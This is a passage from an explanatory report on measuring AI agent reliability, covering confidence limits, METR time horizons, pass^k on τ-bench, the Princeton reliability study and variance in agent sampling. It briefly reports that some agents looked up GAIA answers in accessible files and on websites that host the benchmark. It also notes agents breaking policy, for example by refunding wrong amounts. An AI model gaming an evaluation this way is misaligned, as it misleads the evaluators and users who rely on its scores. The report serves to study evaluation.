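The target for driverless cars is less extreme but still very demanding. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers. They got this figure by dividing 3 by the American death rate, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would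 take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars that drive as safely as humans would probably kill someone within 275 million miles, since human drivers average about three deaths over that distance. So a manufacturer would probably have to estimate the death rate rather than show that it is zero. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Fleets in commercial service do collect such evidence, but they expose the public to the risk while doing so.

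### What prior knowledge can add

These calculations treat the test record as the only evidence, but engineers usually know more. They may have inspected the design or used similar systems for years. Bayesian reasoning combines such knowledge with test results. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that rate predicts the results.

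Someone who knows nothing about the refund agent might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate exceeds x is then (1 − x)^(n+1). After five clean runs, the 95 percent limit is 39 percent, only slightly better than before. The probability that the next run succeeds is 6/7, or 86 percent, and that the next five all succeed is 6/11, or about 55 percent.

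More favourable priors can shorten the testing. One family of priors is equivalent to a number of earlier clean runs, which the engineers add to the ones they observe. With five clean runs observed, they need a prior equivalent to about 294 more to reach a 1 percent limit. Successful use of the same agent at another shop with the same policy and similar customers might justify that prior, but a general feeling that the new instructions are good would not.

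*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that, if prior belief about a system's reliability contributes almost nothing, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours. More generally, the probability that it survives a further s hours is t/(t + s). Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require either a billion failure-free hours of testing or a strong prior belief that the system is reliable.

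Such a belief has to be very strong. Suppose an engineer inspects a flight-control program and is 99.9 percent sure that it has no dangerous fault. She thinks a fault would cause a crash about once in 10,000 hours. The probability of a crash in the next hour is then 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, which is 100 times the target. Such a fault would very probably cause a crash within about 46,000 hours of testing, so if none occurs, her doubt falls to the one in 100,000 needed to meet the target.

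But testing provides almost no evidence about rarer failures. If she gives a 10 percent probability to a fault that causes a crash once in ten million hours, her expected crash rate is still ten times too high, and 46,000 failure-free hours barely change it. She would have to rule out that fault by reasoning about the program. Engineers can sometimes do this for a short program with an exact specification. Nobody can yet inspect the billions of numbers in a language model this way, and few of its tasks have an exact specification.

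### How AI systems break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs match the operational profile, that the trials are independent, and that the system stays the same. These assumptions hold only imperfectly for aircraft software, and they fail for AI systems in ordinary use.

An unrepresentative sample can hide a serious fault. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses half of all valid claims for gifts returned without a receipt, and makes no other mistakes. These claims are 1 percent of requests in October and 10 percent in January. The agent's failure rate is therefore 0.5 percent in October and 5 percent in January. A test on 300 randomly chosen October requests has about a 22 percent chance of finding no failures. The shop can partly solve this by testing gift returns separately, but only if someone thinks of them. Customers also change what they type when they learn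 what works, so engineers may have no data that represents next year's requests.

Repeated runs of one request also give less information than the same number of runs on different requests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents mostly on software tasks, runs each agent several times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on the GPT-5 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if the shop's engineers send 60 different requests five times each, they have 300 runs but perhaps little more than 60 separate pieces of evidence about other requests. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for 60 trials is about 5 percent, compared with 1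 percent for 300 independent trials.

Finally, the system may change before the shop has finished testing it. Strictly, engineers should restart the count each time they change the agent, even to fix a fault that the tests revealed. They should also restart it when the provider updates the underlying model, and changes to the surrounding software can require a restart too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks on METR's old and new testing platforms. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower on the new platform, although the models had not changed. METR suspects that they were sensitive to the platform's prompts and tools. On a revised set of tasks, however, the differences were very small.

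### How small errors compound

So far each trial has been a single decision. An agent may need to take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so it can be likely to fail even if its error rate per step is low. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an error that ruins the task, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through all 100, the agent's error rate per step can be no higher than about one in 2,000.

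The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1 percent per step, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90 percent. An agent that checks its work can therefore be much more reliable on long tasks than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes but doesn't check for them. However, the calculation is too optimistic if an early misunderstanding makes later errors more likely.

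Researchers rarely know how many steps a task contains, and different agents divide the same work differently. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. The agent usually works several times faster than the person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

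To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths. METR (2026) gives the formula, which for a task that takes a person time t amounts to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). When β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

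### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve after noticing that METR's results looked roughly as they would if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work in a task. Engineers call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate, so physicists can describe each type by its half-life. In Ord's model, the 50 percent horizon, h, is the agent's half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h).

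This explains why an agent is less likely to complete two days' work than one. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

The model also predicts that the horizon shrinks as the user demands more reliability. The length of task that an agent completes with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its 50 percent horizon. This ratio is about a third for 80 percent reliability, a seventh for 90 percent and a seventieth for 99 percent. Each further nine, as in 99.9 percent, divides the length by about ten.

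*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimates that public models have 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Under Ord's model, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability corresponds to about 8 hours 40 minutes at 80 percent, 4 hours at 90 percent, 23 minutes at 99 percent and a little over 2 minutes at 99.9 percent.

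Progress would shorten the wait for higher reliability but not remove it. According to Kinniment and colleagues, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held at every level of reliability, the 99 percent horizon would reach 27 hours after about six doublings, or 22 months. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated the same delay at about four years.

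### Where the model fits and where it fails

METR also estimates 80 percent horizons from its results, and these can serve as a check. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5. The 80 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from adjustments METR published in March 2026.

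| Model | METR's 50 percent horizon | METR's 80 percent horizon | Constant-hazard prediction for 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

The prediction is close for the oldest model and more than three times too long for the newest. If the ratio for the 27-hour figure falls within the range of these three models, the corresponding 80 percent horizon would be between about 2.6 and 6.9 hours, compared with the 8 hours 40 minutes the half-life implies.

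Part of the discrepancy arises because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Fitting those failures makes the curve flatter everywhere, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. METR showed the size of the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

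Errors in the human times also distort the result. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. After a rough correction for this noise, four different curves for Opus 4.6 give an 80 percent horizon between a sixth and a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. This is closer than the original tenth to the third that the constant-hazard model predicts, but still well below it.

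Ord gave up the half-life model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. This curve has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents are therefore more likely to fail early in a task than the half-life suggests, and less likely to fail late.

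This might mean that agents become less likely to fail once they have understood a task. It might also be an effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, high for some tasks and low for others. The agent soon fails the hard tasks, so the remaining ones are increasingly easy, and the average hazard falls even though the rate for each task stays the same. Ord raised this possibility in his original article. METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others fits this explanation well.

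The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. With a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours and a k of 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 84 seconds instead of 23 minutes. It is also unclear whether the Weibull curve is the right one. According to Ord, METR's own curve fits slightly better but puts the 99 percent horizon about 20 times higher. He concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". One of the curves that METR tried gives agents at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing any task, however short, a figure loosely based on how often people slip up on trivial work. If agents really have such a floor, their success rate cannot exceed 99.5 percent on even the shortest task, so they have no 99.9 percent horizon.

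The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in the range where these predictions fall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. The model's central assumption is a constant hazard per minute of human work, which would make a 30-minute task much riskier than a 2-minute one. The predicted 99 percent horizon of 23 minutes therefore falls in the range where this assumption is weakest.

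More testing could settle only some of this, as the rule of three shows. The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. An agent that passed all 31 could still have a failure rate of 9 percent on such tasks, and even that figure assumes that the 31 are a random sample of long software tasks, which is not the case. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the others. It does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

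Even the 50 percent horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much stronger evidence for rapid improvement in agents than for any particular time horizon.

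Moving from test tasks to real work changes the operational profile, and this may matter more than the choice of curve. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on context and other people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours should complete 90 to 95 percent of them. A 46 percent success rate on three-hour tasks implies a half-life of under three hours. The comparison is loose because the agents may differ from the model that reached 27 hours, and some of the tasks researchers gave them may have been impossible.

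Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80 percent reliability, with METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. But he extrapolated the METR-style figures from a different index of AI capabilities, so his ratio is weaker evidence than the 46 percent. Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. A team that mostly does one of these jobs would learn little about its own agent's reliability from the overall average.

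## Tests that repeat the same task

Most tests of AI agents use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and report the share of tasks an agent completes with one attempt at each. Agents with the same average can behave very differently, so some researchers instead give each agent every task several times.

### Three ways to score repeated runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits programmers who generate code with AI, because they can test every candidate program automatically and keep one that passes. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. It suits the refund agent better, because the shop can't discard the agent's wrong decisions and keep the right ones. Benchmarks average both figures over their tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

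The obvious way to estimate pass^k is to raise a task's observed success rate to the power k, but for two or more runs this gives answers that are too high on average. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k and estimated it by counting selections of runs instead. If c of n runs succeed,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The kettle request had three successes in five runs. There are ten ways to choose two of those runs, and both succeeded in three of the ten, so pass^2 is 30 percent. Squaring the 60 percent success rate would have given 36 percent. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90 percent.

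Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task agree, regardless of whether they succeed. For each task, testers find the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36 and one with three scores 0.04. A task's score also equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs of it end differently.

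Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. Agent A always succeeds on the same six and fails on the other four, while Agent B has a 60 percent chance of success on every task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Pass@5 makes B look far better, and pass^5 makes it look far worse.

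These are the true values. If testers ran B only five times on each task, they would measure a consistency of about 0.23 on average, because a few runs often agree by luck. Even an agent that settled every task by tossing a coin would score about 0.2 with five runs.

### Tau-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, or tau-bench, to test customer-service agents much like the one in the kettle example. The agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database of orders or flights. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the final database shows the return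 of the bottle and no other change, and if its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

Each repeat of a τ-bench task starts with the same database and the same instructions for the simulated customer, but the customer may word the request differently. Pass^k on this benchmark therefore also measures how well an agent handles variations in a conversation.

In 2024 an agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was only about 25 percent. A 61 percent chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of about 2 percent, so the agent must have been almost certain to pass some tasks and much less likely to pass others. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could also pass a task while breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

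Later versions corrected many of the tasks and added telecom support, banking and voice calls. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate to separate consistency from ability. That ratio would be 1 for agent A and 0.36 for agent B.

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, reports that leading models routinely complete more than 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in a single run. An agent that averages 80 percent on single runs could have a pass^8 anywhere from 17 to 80 percent, depending on how its failures are spread among the tasks. The banking tasks, which require agents to find information in documents, are much harder. The best results at launch were about 25.5 percent for one run and 9.3 percent for four in a row. By August 2026, GPT-5.5 had raised the single-run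 figure to 37.4 percent. On the 278 tasks of *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85 percent in text, while voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent even with clean audio.

### The Princeton study

In the broadest study of repeated runs, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero so that any remaining variation would come from sources other than sampling, such as the way servers do arithmetic.

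The researchers used two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer these questions with over 90 percent accuracy. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, from which the researchers kept only 26 of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, they removed the rest because some had wrong answer keys, some required actions that the policy forbade, and others were ambiguous or referred to dates that had passed.

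The team borrowed its four groups of measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task agree in success or failure |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
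| | Resources | How little cost, time and other resources vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tool calls meet simulated faults, as a share of normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when field names and data formats change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
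| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups, with the Brier score used as the measure of predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still get a good average.

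Agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior varies more. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

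For the robustness tests, the team made a fifth of tool calls vulnerable to faults such as timeouts and server errors, and also changed date formats and renamed fields. Most models handled both well. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. The team used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a great deal on GAIA. The team's explanation is that an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while a GAIA agent searching the open web may start in the wrong direction and compound the mistake.

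To measure predictability, the team asked each agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100 after every task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did best. But nearly all models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved in recent τ-bench results but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a shop decide which refunds to check.

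Recent models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violations on τ-bench were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged both the violations and their severity, so these results depend on another model's reliability.

### Corrections and current scores

The final version of the study corrected a mistake that four outside readers had noticed in the formula for outcome consistency. Princeton's *Methodology* page from March 2026 still shows the old formula. It divided the variance of a task's runs by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, giving a score of −0.25, which the software then raised to 0. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as one with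 three. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is a meaningful measure but a harsher one than the team had intended.

The team also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in three ways, all now closed. Each question was stored in the same file as its answer, in a folder that the agent could open. The names of other folders revealed that the questions came from GAIA. Some agents looked up the answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Such leaks inflate accuracy and could distort consistency in either direction. For example, an agent that finds the answers in only some of its runs will seem erratic.

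In November 2026 Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* listed 15 agents, with scores that combine the two benchmarks. These six include the most and least accurate of the 15.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
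| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, nearly as high as the best agents, because it fails most tasks every time. An agent that completes half its tasks has the lowest score, 0.55. Agents with accuracy near 50 percent have the most room to vary. Consistency could be as low as 0 at 50 percent accuracy, but it could not fall below about 0.44 at 16.7 percent. After a correction for chance in five runs, a score of 0.80 means that two runs of the same task end differently about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for a score of 0.55.

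### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because reliability scores start higher. Most agents score close to 1 on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 and has little room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. The least accurate agent on the tracker fails 83 percent of tasks and the most accurate fails 20 percent, a drop of about three quarters. Between the same two agents, the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.15, or by about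 half, so reliability improves less than accuracy but still considerably.

The overall score is also less independent of accuracy than the team intended, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Much of this correlation comes from the Brier score. An agent that always reports 90 percent confidence would score 0.35 if it completed 20 percent of its tasks and 0.83 if it completed 80 percent, although its confidence would be equally uninformative either way. The consistency group supports the team's claim better, averaging about 0.80 for the four most accurate agents and 0.73 for the other eleven, a modest difference given how much their accuracy differs.

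Unless their accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, as agents A and B do. An agent that never fails is automatically consistent and can be fully confident every time, so critics might reply that agents will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

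In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that reliability may be improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy, since extending their own trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years. They reject the straight line because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't imply stagnation, because if each step took the same time, the failure rate would keep falling tenfold at regular intervals.

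Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about a whole industry, as the team admits. The τ-bench set is especially small, with only 26 tasks. If an agent completes 80 percent of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce it. The team also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and a different one might retry failed steps or check the agent's work. A reviewer on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, adds that neither benchmark represents fields such as healthcare, law or financial analysis, where failures can be more serious.

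The same reviewer objects to the equal weights in the overall score. A bank might care far more about rule violations than about whether an agent's costs vary, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priority. Some of the measures may also be correlated, in which case the average counts the same quality twice. The team replies that users should choose weights for their own purposes and look at the individual measures. It also chose the measures before running the experiments so that its expectations about the results could not influence the choice, which protects against one kind of bias but doesn't make equal weights correct. A high average can also include a weak score. The most accurate agent on the tracker has an overall reliability of 0.85, among the highest, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 that random confidence ratings would produce.

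Rabanser and colleagues do not claim that their score measures reliability as engineers define it. They argue that for AI agents nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks to expect, or what the limits of the operating conditions are. Pass^k is closer to the engineers' definition, at least for the tasks in a benchmark.

Consistency is not always desirable. An agent that suggests the same ideas in every brainstorming session is nearly useless, and an agent that can take several routes to a goal may cope better when one of them is blocked. The team's answer is to leave out any measure that conflicts with an agent's purpose. It defends consistent failure by arguing that developers can find and fix failures that recur on the same tasks, or keep the agent away from those tasks. This works for agent A if the shop can recognise the four tasks it fails. Otherwise, a customer with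 one of those tasks is worse off with A, because it will fail every time she tries again.

### Where the variation comes from

Scores from repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary but not why. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigated chance during a run, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan as possible sources of this variation. The study used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Over ten runs of each task, one agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks but every time on only about 36 percent. It completed the other 42 percent or so in some runs but not all.

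To reduce randomness, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used software that stops other requests on the same server from affecting the model's calculations. This raised pass^3 from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS. But it lowered pass^3 from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a version of Qwen, perhaps because a model that can't vary its approach can't adapt to small changes on the screen. Even with these changes, UI-TARS succeeded in 29.0 percent of single runs, well above its pass^3, so its outcomes still varied. Making each agent follow one written plan in every run did not help consistently either.

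The researchers also tested cosmetic changes to the desktop, which lowered pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could have been due to chance, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

Clearer instructions produced more dependable gains. Some OSWorld instructions have several reasonable interpretations, but the grading program may accept only one, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the program required. In separate tests, they kept the original wording but let agents retry up to five times after a failure, either with no explanation of what had gone wrong or with one from a language model acting as the user. The table gives pass^3 for each approach.

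| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

An average can stay the same while an agent improves on some tasks and gets worse on others, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared results task by task. With clarified instructions, GPT-5 gained 48 more tasks than it lost, counting a task as completed only if GPT-5 completed it in all three runs.

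Real users would probably gain no more from giving feedback than the simulated user did. The simulated user had access to the grading results, while a real user may not notice a mistake, and some actions, such as sending a payment, are hard to undo before trying again. Still, some of an agent's apparent unreliability comes from vague requests. A shop that tells its agent to "be fair about returns" should expect more variation than one that gives it the actual rules.

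The third experiment began with the clarified instructions. After several runs of each task, a program compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan for later runs to follow. Two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6 to 65.1 percent and Kimi's from 38.2 to 42.4 percent. Claude's fell from 67.3 to 63.2 percent after the first round, then rose to 66.2 percent after the second. The researchers suspect that the program's plans for Claude were incomplete because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects the program failed to detect. The method requires information about which runs succeeded, which a company would have to get by checking the agent's work.

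### Minimum scores instead of an average

Anyone deciding whether to let an agent act needs a yes or a no, and an acceptable average score can hide a serious weakness. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, proposes a different method. Hsu formerly led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the proposal.

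Under the proposal, a bank writes a profile for each agent it uses, specifying how much the agent may do without approval, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Testers run the agent repeatedly and report many of the same measures as the Princeton study, without combining them. Before testing, they set minimum results, called floors. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

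One example is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. It reads transactions, drafts an account of what happened and recommends a response, but an analyst must approve any decision. Its floors require that it never attempt to file a report with a regulator, try to contact a customer or invent facts in a draft. It must also recognise when a case falls outside its remit. The profile expires after one month or when the model, tools or controls change materially, whichever comes first. This keeps the bank from relying on test results that may no longer apply after a provider updates its model, but the bank has to keep repeating the tests.

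The proposal also grades the evidence behind a profile. At the lowest level, the bank describes the agent without testing it. At the next, the bank runs its own tests, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. The part of the profile with the weakest evidence determines the overall level.

Minimum scores can change which agent a buyer chooses. Suppose the shop requires at least 75 percent accuracy, 0.80 outcome consistency and 0.60 discrimination. Among the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, the one with the highest overall reliability misses the accuracy minimum by less than half a percentage point, and the most accurate one fails on discrimination. Only two agents meet all three requirements, with accuracies of 79.0 and 79.1 percent. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy would pass if consistency were the only requirement, so a minimum for consistency makes sense only alongside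 one for accuracy.

Choosing floors takes judgment, as choosing weights for an average does, and the near miss on accuracy shows how much can depend on a small difference. But floors are easier to question than weights, because anyone can see which requirement an agent failed. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times testers should repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies or its errors could be serious. The answer matters most for floors that allow no failures, because a short run of tests without a failure proves little. The bank would depend on its other controls to stop any forbidden actions the tests missed.

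## Laboratory studies of why the same input gives different outputs

An agent's results can vary for reasons outside the language model, such as a web page that changes between runs. Laboratory work has focused on the model and the software that runs it, because researchers can hold everything else fixed. The software deliberately draws each token at random, but researchers have found that the arithmetic used to calculate the probabilities can also give slightly different results from run to run.

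### Deliberate randomness

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which makes the token with the highest score more likely.

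In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) apply the formula to a support agent starting on a refund dispute. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The last column of the table, calculated from their probabilities, gives the chance that two runs begin with different steps.

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two runs differ |
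|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 53% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% | 68% |

The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so programs treat that setting as a special case. Developers don't always choose it, because text made only of the most likely tokens can become repetitive. As a compromise, they can discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

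The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. An engineer who fixes the seed can therefore replay a random run exactly if the probabilities are also the same, but they often differ slightly.

### Sums that depend on the order of addition

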